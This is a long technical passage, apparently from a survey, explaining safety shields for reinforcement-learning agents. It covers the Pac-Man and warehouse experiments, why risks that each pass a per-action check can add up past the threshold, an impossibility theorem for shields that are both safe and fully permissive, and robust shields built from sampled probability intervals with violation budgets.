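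The comparison also favours the shield because the unshielded agent is simple. Apart from the distance to the nearest dot, its features describe only immediate danger from ghosts. It cannot learn to stay out of a dead end when a ghost is four steps behind, because its features cannot represent that situation. An agent that observed the whole maze might learn some of what the shield provides, but ghosts would catch it many times while it learned.

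### Results in the warehouse

In the warehouse, the agent drives a forklift truck that takes packages from shelves to an exit while other trucks do the same. Some corridors may be too narrow for two trucks to pass each other. In the graph, crossings are nodes and corridors are edges. The fragment includes the trucks' positions but not which packages are still on the shelves. The agent earns 20 points for loading a package and 20 for delivering it, and loses 1 point per step. A run ends with a bonus of 500 for delivering everything or a penalty of 500 for a collision.

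All trucks have to pass through the area near the exit, so most of the danger is there. Jansen and colleagues shielded only the crossings closest to the exit and varied how many they included.

| Crossings shielded | Average score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −186 | 0.16 |
| 2 | −27.6 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 303 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 420 | 0.71 |

With eight shielded crossings, the share of runs that ended in a collision fell from 84% to 29%. The first four crossings account for more than three quarters of this improvement, and shielding more than eight had very little further effect. A shield for a few well-chosen states can therefore provide most of the benefit of a complete one. Because shielding more crossings barely helped, most of the remaining collisions must have had other causes, such as risks that the shield permitted, the short horizon or errors in the model of the other trucks.

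### Why so small a model prevents many violations

The fragment can leave out most of the game because most of it doesn't affect whether a ghost catches Pac-Man. Once the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts are known, for example, information about the dots doesn't improve the prediction of a capture. The risk calculated for those positions therefore applies to every arrangement of dots that can occur with them, about 10³⁸ in the classic maze. An agent that stored a separate value for every state of the full MDP would have to learn about the same danger repeatedly.

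The model checker also examines combinations that the agent would rarely or never meet in training. A trap that requires two ghosts at particular crossings might come up once in a thousand games, so a learning agent would probably not meet it in its first 300. The model checker still includes it because the calculation covers all positions.

Many captures become unavoidable several steps before they happen. Suppose Pac-Man is at the entrance to a dead end four cells deep, with a dot at the far end and a ghost three cells behind that always follows. Entering is dangerous even though no ghost is one step away, because the ghost can reach the end of the passage in seven moves and there is no other way out. Seven moves is within the shield's ten-step horizon, so the shield can block the first step into the passage. The agent in the experiments is poorly equipped to learn this danger because its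 features do not register the ghost in time. It also multiplies a reward or penalty by 0.8 for each step of delay, so a loss of 500 points seven steps ahead counts as only about 105.

The shield is also in place from the first episode, so even the agent's random moves come from the list of allowed actions. Without a shield, an agent that makes 5% of its moves at random can end the game with one such move next to a ghost. Shielded episodes last longer, and the agent gains more experience of collecting dots. Jansen and colleagues report that learning needed orders of magnitude fewer episodes.

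These advantages depend on the calculated risks being correct, and a shortcut in the calculation can make the risks wrong even if the model of each ghost is perfect.

### Analysing each ghost separately

The number of states grows quickly with the number of ghosts. In a maze with 250 places, the positions of Pac-Man and four ghosts can be combined in 250⁵ ways, or about 10¹². With only one ghost there are 62,500 combinations. Jansen and colleagues therefore computed the risk from each ghost as if the others did not exist, and then combined the results by the inclusion-exclusion principle. For two ghosts with risks v₁ and v₂, the combined risk is

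v₁ + v₂ − v₁ · v₂.

For example, risks of 0.1 and 0.2 give 0.28. The paper's justification is that collisions with different adversaries are stochastically independent. This is reasonable if Pac-Man follows a fixed route and the ghosts do not react to each other. But v₁ and v₂ are minimal risks, and Pac-Man may need a different route to achieve each.

Combining the risks from separate ghosts can underestimate the true risk, as a simple example (not from the paper) shows. A corridor is nine cells long, with a ghost in the first cell and another in the last. Pac-Man is in the middle, and both ghosts always move towards it at its own speed. Pac-Man could escape either ghost alone by running away from it and out of the corridor, so v₁ and v₂ are both 0, and the combined risk is 0 + 0 − 0 · 0 = 0. With both ghosts present, however, Pac-Man is certain to be caught within four steps.

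By then no shield can help, so the error matters earlier, while Pac-Man can still avoid the corridor. Suppose Pac-Man is at the left entrance, with one ghost two cells behind it and the other at the far end of the corridor. It can enter the corridor or turn off into an open part of the maze where it can get away from both ghosts. A joint analysis gives entering a risk of 1 and turning off a risk of 0, so a shield with any positive δ blocks entering. The separate analysis gives both actions a risk of 0, because Pac-Man could run through the corridor and out the other end if only the rear ghost were there, and could turn back if only the front ghost were there. The shield therefore allows Pac-Man to enter, and a dot in the corridor would give the agent a reason to do so.

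Jansen and colleagues also use this kind of encirclement to explain their weakest results, the low win rates with three and four ghosts. They think a ten-step horizon is too short to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded for as long as it takes to clear the maze. This is plausible for large mazes, where ghosts can close off an area from far away. But the trap in the corridor closes within the ten steps, and a longer horizon would not reveal it, because Pac-Man could escape each ghost for any number of steps if that ghost were the only one.

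The published results cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The maze and the number of ghosts vary across the tables, but the horizon is always ten steps, and the mazes with more ghosts are also larger. A larger maze takes longer to clear, which lowers the win rate even if the risk per step stays the same. Computing the shield for two ghosts in a small maze both jointly and separately, with the same horizon, would help test the shortcut. If the joint shield prevented many more captures, the shortcut would be at least part of the cause. Running the separate analysis with a longer horizon would test the authors' explanation in the same way.

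### Who writes the fragment

Someone has to decide what belongs in the fragment and write it in a form a model checker can read. For the Pac-Man and warehouse experiments, a script generated the mazes and floor plans in the language of the model checker PRISM. Pranger and Könighofer have since turned much of this work into general software. Their library TempestPy, presented in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, connects the shield-building program Tempest to Gymnasium, a widely used interface for training environments. The user supplies a model, a safety property and a threshold, for example a limit of 0.05 on the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps.

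The software comes with a collection of grid worlds called MiniGridSafe, some with slippery floors and some with other moving figures. It generates models of these worlds automatically, as mentioned in the tank case. It treats the moving figures as opponents, like the environment in the tank's game, so nobody has to estimate how they behave.

Pranger and Könighofer count violations directly, which makes their results easier to interpret than win rates. In one of the worlds, the agent must cross slippery tiles beside a pool of lava. Over five training runs per setting, shielded agents with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 fell in only a few times and reached a high reward early. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training, which readers could not have seen from the reward alone.

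Outside these prepared worlds, the user still has to write the model and a translation function that maps each observation the agent receives to a state of the model. If a truck is 3.9 metres along a corridor and the function places it in the wrong cell, the shield looks up the risks of the wrong state. Tempest can also handle only small state spaces, because it currently stores the states of a model one by one.

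The 2026 version of Tempest also computes risks by methods with proven error bounds, including for models with opponents. These bounds limit numerical error but don't guarantee that the model matches the real system. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep a system out of every state marked as a collision, but cannot ensure that a vision system recognizes the object in front of it. If people sometimes walk across the corridors of a real warehouse but the model contains only trucks, even a correct calculation will leave out the risk of hitting them.

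## A five-state example: small permitted risks that add up

Ghosts still caught many of the shielded Pac-Man agents, and the published results do not show how often the shield had permitted the risk. Heck and colleagues study permitted risks in isolation. They assume that the shield's designers know the MDP exactly, including every probability, and can compute risks over an unlimited horizon. Even then, a shield that judges each action separately may let the total risk rise above the safety threshold. No general shielding method can fully correct this without also blocking some agents that would have stayed below the threshold without a shield.

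### Two shortcuts and an unavoidable risk

The paper's first example has five states and uses only letters, but it can describe a drone that flies a route in three legs. On each of the first two legs, the drone can take a shortcut with a crash probability of 0.1 or a longer route with no risk. The third leg has only one route, with a crash probability of 0.1. The five states are the starts of the three legs, the crash and the arrival. The safety threshold ν is 0.2.

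At the start of each leg, the minimal risk is 0.1, because the drone can avoid everything except the last danger. Taking a shortcut raises the risk to 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.19. A δ-shield with δ = 0.5 allows the shortcut on the first leg because half the shortcut's risk, 0.095, is below the longer way's risk of 0.1. If the drone survives, the numbers are the same on the second leg, so the shield allows that shortcut too.

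| Shortcuts taken | Probability of a crash | Within the threshold of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | yes |
| Either one | 0.19 | yes |
| Both | 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 | no |

Changing δ does not help, because the two decisions involve the same numbers and the shield therefore treats both shortcuts alike. It allows both up to a δ of about 0.526 and blocks both above that value, even though taking one shortcut would have been acceptable. With ten optional shortcuts instead of two, the shield with δ = 0.5 would still compare 0.19 with 0.1 each time, and a drone that took them all would crash with probability 0.69.

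The δ rule does not contain the threshold, so it can also go wrong in a single decision. Suppose the safest action has a risk of 0.2 and another has a risk of 0.3. A shield with δ = 0.5 allows the second action, even though no policy that takes it can meet a threshold of 0.2. The shield can also make the opposite error. If the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks every risky action, even when every policy stays below the threshold. Heck and colleagues prove that for every δ and every threshold strictly between 0 and 1, each error occurs in some MDP.

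### Does a risk that the drone survived still count?

Könighofer and colleagues described the accumulation problem earlier, using a chain of four steps. At each step, action B leads to a bad state with probability 0.1 and action A is harmless. The specification limits the probability of a violation to 0.1 within the four steps, so the agent may take B once. They consider three possible shields:

- One always allows B, because the agent can still meet the specification by choosing A from then on.
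- One allows B only if the agent has not taken it before.
- One never allows B.

They prefer to allow B every time, and acknowledge that an agent may then take it at every step and violate the specification. Its risk would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34. They object to keeping count because such a shield restricts the agent for earlier risks that did no harm, and because such policies tend to be conservative and hard to compute. Never allowing B works in this chain, but in other MDPs the same principle can leave the agent with no allowed action.

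The objection has some force, because a drone that takes the shortcut on the second leg has a crash risk of 0.19 from that point, whether or not it took the first shortcut. If only the future matters, the two cases should be treated the same. But the specification limits the probability of a crash from the initial state, before anyone knows which drones will survive. If a thousand drones take both shortcuts, about 100 crash on the first leg, 90 on the second and 81 on the third, for a total of about 271. An operator who promised at most 200 crashes has broken that promise, even though each surviving drone faced only the usual risk at each decision.

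Unlike the water tank's shield, a shield here therefore needs memory to keep the guarantee. Heck and colleagues give one for this example. If the drone does not choose at random, their shield blocks the second shortcut after the drone has taken the first and allows every other choice. The risk is then at most 0.19, and the drone can still follow any of the three acceptable plans.

### Why no shield is both safe and fully permissive

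Memory solves the problem of the two shortcuts, but not the problem in general. Call a policy safe if it meets the threshold from the initial state. An ideal shield would have two properties:

- Safety: whatever policy the agent follows, the policy that results from the shield's corrections is safe.
- Full permissiveness: if the agent's own policy is safe, the shield never changes any of its choices.

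For a threshold of zero, a shield can have both correctness and minimal interference, the two properties that Alshiekh and colleagues proved for the water tank. Heck and colleagues prove that for every threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP in which no shield has both.

In the version with a threshold of 0.5, the agent enters a left or a right room with equal probability. Each room offers a safe action and a fatal one, so the agent has four deterministic policies.

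| Left room | Right room | Probability of death | Safe policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe action | safe action | 0 | yes |
| fatal action | safe action | 0.5 | yes |
| safe action | fatal action | 0.5 | yes |
| fatal action | fatal action | 1 | no |

Suppose a shield is both safe and fully permissive, and the agent proposes the fatal action in the left room. The agent may be following the policy in the second row, which is safe, so the shield has to allow the action. By the same reasoning with the third row, it has to allow the fatal action in the right room. An agent that follows the policy in the fourth row is then not blocked in either room and dies with certainty. The shield is therefore not safe, which contradicts the assumption.

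The argument works because each run passes through only one room. When the agent proposes the fatal action in the left room, whether the shield should block it depends on what the agent would have done in the right room, and the run contains no information about that. More generally, a shield that allows two policies must also allow any policy whose every run could have come from one of them.

The same contradiction can arise with thresholds other than 0.5. For a threshold of 0.1, let the first move lead to each room with probability 0.05, directly to death with probability 0.05, and otherwise to safety. Choosing the fatal action in one room then gives a total risk of exactly 0.1, and choosing it in both gives 0.15.

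More data, more memory or a faster computer would not change the result, because the proof already assumes the shield has an exact model and a complete record of the run. With access to the agent's policy, a program could avoid this limit by checking both rooms in advance, but it would verify only that agent and would have to repeat the check whenever training changed the policy. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids the theorem's limit in another way, by adding safety information to the state, such as a violation budget, which the next case explains.

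The theorem also implies little about any particular application, because it proves only that some MDPs require a choice between the two properties. For a drone that does not choose at random, for example, the shield with a memory has both. Experiments are needed to measure how much permissiveness a safe shield must give up in practice.

### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

A run shows only one branch of what might have happened, so a shield has to assume something about the others. An optimistic shield assumes the agent would have taken the safest actions there, and a pessimistic shield assumes it would have taken the most dangerous.

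The optimistic shield keeps a running total called the incurred risk:

incurred risk = Σ pₖ · (vₖ − m(sₖ)),

where the sum runs over all choices so far, including the one that the agent is now proposing. Here m(sₖ) is the minimal risk in the state where the agent made choice k, and vₖ is the minimal risk that remains after that choice. If the choice is a random mixture of actions, vₖ is the corresponding average. The factor pₖ is the probability that a run follows the present path as far as sₖ. The shield allows a choice as long as the incurred risk is at most ν − m(s₀), the difference between the threshold and the minimal risk at the start. Otherwise it permits only the safest actions.

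For the drone, this difference is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Heck and colleagues consider an agent that tosses a fair coin to decide whether to take the first shortcut. The minimal risk after this choice is 0.5 · 0.19 + 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.145, so the incurred risk is 0.045, and the shield allows it. An agent that always takes the first shortcut incurs 0.09, which the shield also allows. Taking the second shortcut as well would add 0.9 · 0.09 = 0.081, for a total of 0.171, so the optimistic shield correctly blocks it.

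However, it fails if the agent tosses the coin on the first leg and then always takes the second shortcut. (This calculation is not in the paper.) On the second leg, the incurred risk is 0.0855 for a run that took the first shortcut and 0.09 for a run that took the long way. Both are below 0.1, so the shield never intervenes. Yet the policy's total risk is 0.2305, because the total includes both paths, while each run's incurred risk includes only its own. The same failure is more extreme in the two rooms. In either room, the fatal action incurs a risk of 0.5 · 1 = 0.5, which is just within the limit, so an agent that always chooses it dies in every run.

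The pessimistic shield keeps the opposite total, the incurred safety, which measures how far the agent's choices have reduced the highest possible risk. For the drone, the highest possible risk is 0.271, so the agent has to reduce it by at least 0.071 before the shield allows anything other than the safest actions. Tossing a coin on the first leg reduces it by only 0.0405, to 0.2305, so the shield replaces this choice with the long way. Taking the long way reduces the risk by 0.081, so the drone may then take the second shortcut. But it can never take the first shortcut, although doing so and then taking the long way would be equally safe. In the two rooms, this shield never permits the fatal action.

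Each of these shields has one of the two ideal properties in full and a weaker form of the other. The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it guarantees only that the choices on the path taken are always compatible with some safe policy. The pessimistic shield is safe for every agent, and it blocks a choice only if the choices so far are compatible with some unsafe policy. This does little to limit what it blocks, because almost any behaviour early in a run is compatible with some unsafe policy. When the threshold is zero, both shields reduce to the absolute shield.

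### Saturated shields

A pessimistic shield forbids more than safety requires. In the two-room example, a shield could allow the fatal action on the left and forbid it on the right. Every agent would then have a risk of at most 0.5. This shield is saturated, meaning that it is safe but allowing one more policy would make it unsafe.

An MDP can have many saturated shields, and none of them is the most permissive overall. Here, one allows the fatal action only on the left and another only on the right. Others allow it on both sides, with probability limits that add up to 1, such as 0.3 on the left and 0.7 on the right. Safety alone gives no reason to prefer either room, so someone has to decide which matters more.

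Merging saturated shields is dangerous. Suppose one shield permits the fatal action on the left and another permits it on the right. Each is safe on its own, but a merged shield that allows whatever either of them allows lets the agent die in every run. Merging all saturated shields of an MDP in this way produces a shield that allows exactly the same policies as the optimistic shield.

Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield exists for every MDP and every threshold. The general proof relies on the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that guarantees certain objects exist without constructing them, so it does not provide an algorithm. In practice, they approach a saturated shield step by step, using records of what an agent tries to do.

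### Building a safe shield from a log

The offline method starts with a log of an agent's behaviour and a shield that allows only the safest actions. Each log entry is a history and the choice that the agent proposed next. For each entry in order, the method provisionally allows the choice and computes the highest risk of any policy that the enlarged shield allows. If this risk is at most ν, the choice stays allowed. Otherwise the method discards it. The shield is safe at every stage, and each decision it has made about the log agrees with that of some saturated shield.

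For the drone, suppose the log contains these three entries:

| Entry | Highest risk if the shield allows it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First shortcut | 0.19 | kept |
| Second shortcut after the first | 0.271 | discarded |
| Second shortcut after the long way | 0.19 | kept |

The resulting shield lets the drone take either shortcut but not both. If the first two entries were for the two rooms instead, the method would keep whichever fatal action came first and discard the other, because allowing both gives a risk of 1.

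The order of the entries therefore matters. The method never withdraws a permission, so a useless risk that it accepts early can leave no room for a valuable one later. This could be a problem for a learning agent, whose first actions are largely random. Heck and colleagues suggest using another shield to filter the early choices.

The online method needs no log in advance. In the first episode, it allows only the safest actions and records what the agent proposes. After the episode, it adds as many of these proposals to the shield as it safely can, and the enlarged shield applies from the next episode. The agent therefore has to propose a risky choice and have it blocked once before the shield can allow it.

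Updating the shield after every step, instead of waiting for the end of the episode, would be unsafe. Suppose the shield for the two rooms still allows only safe actions, and the agent proposes the fatal action on the left. Also allowing this action gives a shield with a risk of 0.5, which is acceptable, so the agent could proceed at once. If the coin had sent the agent to the right, the same calculation would have allowed the fatal action there. The agent would die whichever way the coin fell, even though each shield is safe when used from the start of an episode.

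The threshold applies to each episode separately, so a safe shield with a threshold of 0.05 may permit up to 1,000 violations on average over 20,000 training episodes. If even one violation during training is unacceptable, the designers have to choose a much lower threshold or define all of training as a single episode.

Both methods can also decide by the current state alone. Such a memoryless shield takes less space and needs less data, because a permission learned in one run applies to every run that reaches the same state. But it cannot distinguish a drone that took the first shortcut from one that did not, so it has to forbid one of the two shortcuts altogether. A compromise is to use only the last few steps of the history, and one step would be enough for the drone. Heck and colleagues plan to investigate such shields further.

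### Experiments

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on 36 combinations of four models, three agents and three thresholds. One model is a slippery corridor with a pit on a 5 × 3 grid. Two are drone deliveries on larger grids, with obstacles and a zone where the drone may hit other drones. The fourth is a power management problem, where the goal is to serve as many requests as possible before a device's battery runs out. The models have between 15 and about 87,000 states. The greedy agent pursues reward and ignores safety, the timid agent was trained to prefer safe choices, and the third picks actions at random.

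In all four models, some policy avoids the bad states with certainty, so the ratio rule of Jansen and colleagues behaves just like an absolute shield. The experiments therefore also include an additive δ-shield, which uses the difference between two risks instead of their ratio. For each shield, the results show the probability of reaching a bad state and the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed during the first 50 steps. The next table gives both for the greedy agent in power management. Without a shield, this agent reaches a bad state with probability 0.479.

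| Threshold | Absolute | Additive δ-shield | Offline | Online | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 (77%) | 0.479 (100%) | 0.010 (79%) | 0.010 (79%) | 0.009 (79%) |
| 0.05 | 0 (77%) | 0.479 (100%) | 0.050 (85%) | 0.047 (84%) | 0.044 (84%) |
| 0.2 | 0 (77%) | 0.479 (100%) | 0.097 (91%) | 0.062 (87%) | 0.155 (92%) |

The additive δ-shield blocked almost nothing at any threshold. Each choice must have passed the shield's test, yet together the choices led to a bad state almost half the time, just as the drone's two shortcuts together exceed the threshold. The offline shield stayed within every threshold while blocking only 9 to 21% of the agent's choices. Over all 36 combinations, the additive δ-shield exceeded the threshold in 12, and the offline shield in none.

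The optimistic shield was also too permissive. In power management it allowed nearly all of the greedy agent's choices, and the agent reached a bad state in about 16% of simulated runs even with a threshold of 0.01. The 16% figure probably understates the risk because the runs ended after 50 steps, whereas the 0.479 comes from model checking. The pessimistic shield was safe but allowed hardly anything beyond what the absolute shield allowed.

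Safe shields sometimes allowed very little. The following table shows the share of choices allowed in some of the less favourable cases.

| Model and agent | Threshold | Risk without a shield | Absolute | Additive δ-shield | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy | 0.05 | 0.125 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Corridor, greedy | 0.1 | 0.125 | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Large drone grid, greedy | 0.01 | 0.912 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
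| Large drone grid, greedy | 0.2 | 0.912 | 16% | 92% | 74% |
| Small drone grid, random | 0.2 | 0.962 | 72% | 84% | 72% |
| Small drone grid, timid | 0.2 | 0.014 | 55% | 100% | 86% |

In the corridor, 2% of 50 steps is one step, so the greedy agent probably made one permitted move and then kept proposing an action that the shield blocked. In nine of the 36 combinations, the offline shield allowed no more than the absolute shield did.

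In the last row, the offline shield blocked about one in seven of the timid agent's choices, even though that agent's risk without any shield is only 0.014, far below the threshold of 0.2. The impossibility theorem predicts this unnecessary blocking, because a safe shield has to guard against every agent that might have made the same choices so far, including much more dangerous ones. The additive δ-shield blocked none of the timid agent's choices, and in all of the last three rows it allowed more than the offline shield while staying within the threshold. Its construction did not guarantee this, however, and designers could find out only by checking the shielded agent separately.

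For the random agent on the small drone grid, the offline shield seems to have lacked suitable data. A random agent rarely repeats a long history, so permissions tied to one history are seldom reused. The memoryless shield allowed 81% of this agent's choices, against 72% for the offline shield, which supports this explanation. Elsewhere, ignoring history made the shield more restrictive. In the corridor with the greedy agent and a threshold of 0.1, the memoryless shield allowed 2% of choices and the offline shield 20%.

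### The cost in data and memory

The offline shields in these comparisons used logs of a million steps. In most cases, though not for the greedy agent on the small drone grid, far fewer would have been enough, because permissiveness came close to its final level after 40,000 steps, or 800 episodes of 50 steps. That many episodes are easy to simulate but hard to fly with a real drone, which must also avoid crashing while it collects the log. The online method addresses this by collecting its data under a safe shield, and its shields were usually only slightly less permissive than the offline ones.

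The absolute shield added between 1 and 11 megabytes to the simulator's memory use, the offline shield between 40 and 391, and the online shield between 72 and 432. Memory use depends on how many different histories the shield has to store, so a larger model does not always need more. The online shield needed more than four times as much memory for the small drone grid as for the large one. For power management, the memoryless shield needed 27 megabytes, compared with 391 for the offline shield.

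Speed was not a serious obstacle at this scale. With 50-step episodes, the online shield answered at least 700 queries per second, while the absolute shield answered more than 2,000. The online shield slows down as episodes get longer. On the small drone grid, its rate fell from 2,200 queries per second with 10-step episodes to 300 with 200-step episodes.

The experiments do not show how well an agent learns under these shields. They use agents with fixed policies and measure permissiveness instead of reward, although blocking one important choice may reduce reward more than blocking many trivial ones. The convergence argument from the water tank also does not directly apply, because an online shield changes between episodes for as long as it keeps permitting new choices.

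All these methods also require the full MDP. Heck and colleagues expect their framework to extend to cases where only a safety-relevant fragment is known, but leave this to future work because the guarantees and the relation between the fragment and the full MDP need careful treatment. The drone example illustrates one difficulty. Suppose half of the drone's parcels are late, and the agent takes both shortcuts with a late parcel and neither with the others. Its total risk is 0.5 · 0.271 + 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.1855, so the policy is safe. An optimistic shield whose MDP records lateness weights a late run by one half, computes an incurred risk of 0.0855, and allows both shortcuts. Lateness has no effect on the chance of a crash, so a fragment would leave it out. The shield would then treat the late run as if the agent always flew that way, compute an incurred risk of 0.171, and block the second shortcut.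 It would no longer be fully permissive, even though the fragment contains everything that affects the chance of a crash.

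## Sampled data: a shield for unknown transition probabilities

The drone's shields required the exact probability of every transition. Designers of real systems rarely know these probabilities, though they may have records of earlier runs or a simulator. For Pac-Man, Jansen and colleagues counted the ghosts' moves and treated the estimates as exact. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also start from counts, but turn each count into a range of probabilities and build a shield that is safe for every value in the range.

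### How a best estimate goes wrong

Suppose a shortcut has a crash probability of 0.08 and the shield should block anything above 0.05. The designers try the shortcut 50 times in a simulator and use the fraction of tries that crash as their estimate. There is a 23% chance that they see at most two crashes, in which case the estimate is 0.04 or lower and the shield allows the shortcut.

The problem gets worse with more actions. If there are 20 such shortcuts, all equally dangerous, the chance that at least one gets an estimate of 0.04 or lower is above 99%. A shield built on these estimates allows exactly the shortcuts whose danger the sample underestimated. The estimates may be correct on average over all actions, but they are too low over the actions that the shield allows. If shortcuts earn more reward, the agent will learn to use the ones that the shield allows.

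### From counts to intervals

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how far an estimate is likely to be from the truth. If an action has been sampled n times, the true probability of a given next state differs from the observed share by at most

w = √( ln(2/error) / (2n) ),

except with a probability of at most "error". For an error of 0.0001, the half-width w is about 0.07 after 1,000 samples. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about 50,000 samples, because an interval a tenth as wide needs a hundred times as much data.

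The error for each interval has to be this small because all the intervals must be correct at once. With 500 intervals and an error of 0.0001 each, the probability that at least one is wrong is at most 0.05, which gives the whole model a confidence of 95%. Larger models need a smaller error per interval, but this widens the intervals only a little because the half-width depends on the error through a logarithm. A grid with 225 squares and five actions has 253,125 conceivable transitions, and the half-width after 1,000 samples is then 0.09 instead of 0.07. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.99% widens it only to about 0.106.

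Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use Clopper-Pearson intervals, which are often much narrower for rare events than those from Hoeffding's inequality. If none of 1,000 samples ended in a crash, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of about 0.07 on the crash probability at an error probability of 0.0001, while the Clopper-Pearson bound is just below 0.01. The narrower intervals are useful for shields because dangerous transitions are often rare.

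A transition that never appears in the samples may still be possible. If every action might lead to a crash with a probability of almost 0.01, the risk would add up over a long run until no shield could meet a reasonable threshold. The paper therefore assumes that the designers know either the transition graph or a minimum probability p_min for every possible transition. In the second case, they add up the lower ends of the intervals for all the next states they have observed. If the sum exceeds 1 − p_min, the remaining probability is less than p_min, so they can rule out any other transition. For an action that always led to the same state, this takes 194 samples with a p_min of 0.05 and 986 with a p_min of 0.01, again at an error of 0.0001.

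The confidence level is separate from the safety threshold. A threshold of 0.05 limits the share of runs that end in a violation. A confidence of 95% means that if many teams each collected their own data, at least 95% of them would get a model that contains the true probabilities. A team with a wrong model uses it in every run, so the share of its runs that end in a violation may exceed the threshold.

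### A game against the worst probabilities

The intervals turn the MDP into a robust MDP, in which the agent plays against an imaginary adversary. The agent chooses an action, and the adversary chooses the probabilities of the next states. These must lie in their intervals and add up to 1. The minimal risk m(s) from the first case becomes a worst-case risk:

r(s) = min over a of max over P of Σ P(s′) · r(s′),

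where P ranges over the probabilities that the intervals permit for action a in state s. If the true probabilities lie in the intervals, they are among the adversary's options, so the true minimal risk cannot exceed r(s).

The adversary's best choice is easy to find. The adversary gives as much probability as possible to the most dangerous next state, then to the second most dangerous, and so on. For the robot on the ledge, the slow crossing leads to the pit with probability 0.05, back to the ledge with 0.5 and to the customer with 0.45. Suppose the observed shares equal these values and the half-width is 0.07. The adversary then raises the pit's probability to 0.12, lowers the customer's to 0.38 and leaves the ledge's at 0.5. The worst-case risk on the ledge is 0.12 / 0.5 = 0.24, compared with a true minimal risk of 0.1.

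The next table shows how this affects the whole delivery, with Hoeffding intervals, an error of 0.0001 for each and a known transition graph. The threshold is 0.05. (These calculations are not from the paper.)

| Samples per action | Half-width | Lowest worst-case risk from the depot | Worst-case risk of the detour with a fast crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.070 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| 5,000 | 0.031 | 0.038 | 0.054 |
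| 50,000 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.044 |
| Exact probabilities | 0 | 0.020 | 0.040 |

With 1,000 samples, no shield exists, because even the safest policy might exceed the threshold. With 5,000, a shield exists, but it cannot let the robot always cross fast after straying onto the ledge, although the true risk of doing so is only 0.04. That policy becomes acceptable at about 8,900 samples.

The adversary is also stronger than any real environment, because it can choose different probabilities for every state and action and even change them during a run. In a grid world where the floor is equally slippery everywhere, it may still make each square as slippery as that square's interval permits. Designers who know that the squares are alike can pool the samples from all of them and get much narrower intervals, but other designers can't. Letting the adversary choose the probabilities independently does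 make r(s) efficient to compute, whereas the general problem with linked probabilities is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm for it is known.

### A budget for violations

The five-state example showed that a shield has to keep track of the risks an agent has already taken. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do this with a violation budget, the probability of violation that the agent may still spend from its present state onward. The budget starts at the safety threshold ν. At each step, the agent chooses an action and also decides what budget y(s′) it will have in each possible next state s′. The shield accepts this if two conditions hold:

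- y(s′) is at least the worst-case risk r(s′) in every next state.
- The average of the new budgets, under the worst probabilities in the intervals, is at most the current budget.

The agent may also choose a random mixture of actions, in which case the second condition applies to the mixture as a whole.

A bad state has a worst-case risk of 1, so an agent that reaches one must have assigned it a budget of 1. The average budget never rises, whatever the adversary does. The probability of reaching a bad state therefore cannot exceed the starting budget ν.

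For the drone with two shortcuts and a threshold of 0.2, the rule allows and blocks the same shortcuts as the shield with a memory. The first shortcut uses 0.1 of the crash budget and leaves 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11, for the second leg. The second shortcut needs 0.19, so the shield blocks it. If the drone takes the long way first, it still has the full 0.2 and may take the second shortcut.

The budget also removes an unnecessary restriction on the delivery robot. With exact probabilities and a threshold of 0.05, the robot can take the detour and assign a budget of 0 to the customer and 0.25 to the ledge, since 0.2 · 0.25 = 0.05. The fast crossing needs a budget of only 0.2, so the robot may use it and earn 3.6 points instead of 3. The simple shield from the first case blocked this policy because it evaluated the ledge in isolation.

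The minimal risks must be upper bounds, but ordinary value iteration approaches the true values from below. If the designers stopped it when the ledge's value was 0.0875, short of the true 0.1, the robot could arrive there with a budget of 0.0875 and have no permitted action. Crossing slowly would leave at most 0.075 for the next attempt, below the required 0.0875. The paper therefore requires values for which the safest action always fits within the budget.

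*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* introduced this kind of budget, under the name "safety level", for MDPs whose safety-relevant probabilities are known. It proved that the best policy under the exact shield is also the best among all safe policies. The shield was tested in six simulated environments with violation limits between 0.001 and 0.05. The largest environment had more than 100,000 safety-relevant states. The shielded agents stayed safe throughout training and clearly outperformed two standard algorithms that learn under a cost limit. They usually learned a little more slowly than unshielded agents. The difference was much larger in two worlds with lava, where the shielded agent had to find a way around the lava while the unshielded agent went straight ahead. The paper called the need for known probabilities a strong assumption, which the robust shield removes.

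### Committing to a division of the risk

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield is safe and admits every policy that is safe for the robust MDP. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can be both safe and fully permissive at every threshold between 0 and 1. The example accompanying that theorem shows why both results hold, although they seem to contradict each other.

In that example, with two rooms and a threshold of 0.5, the budget rule requires the agent to assign a budget to each room before it knows which one it will enter. The two budgets may average at most 0.5, and choosing the fatal action with certainty requires a budget of 1.

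| Budget on the left | Budget on the right | Average | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | fatal action on the left only |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | fatal action on the right only |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | fatal action with probability up to 0.3 on the left and 0.7 on the right |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | nothing, because the shield rejects this division |

Every safe policy fits one of the permitted divisions. If a policy chooses the fatal action with probability l on the left and r on the right, it is safe exactly when l + r is at most 1, and the agent can then use l and r as its budgets. A policy that always chooses the fatal action in both rooms fits none of the permitted divisions.

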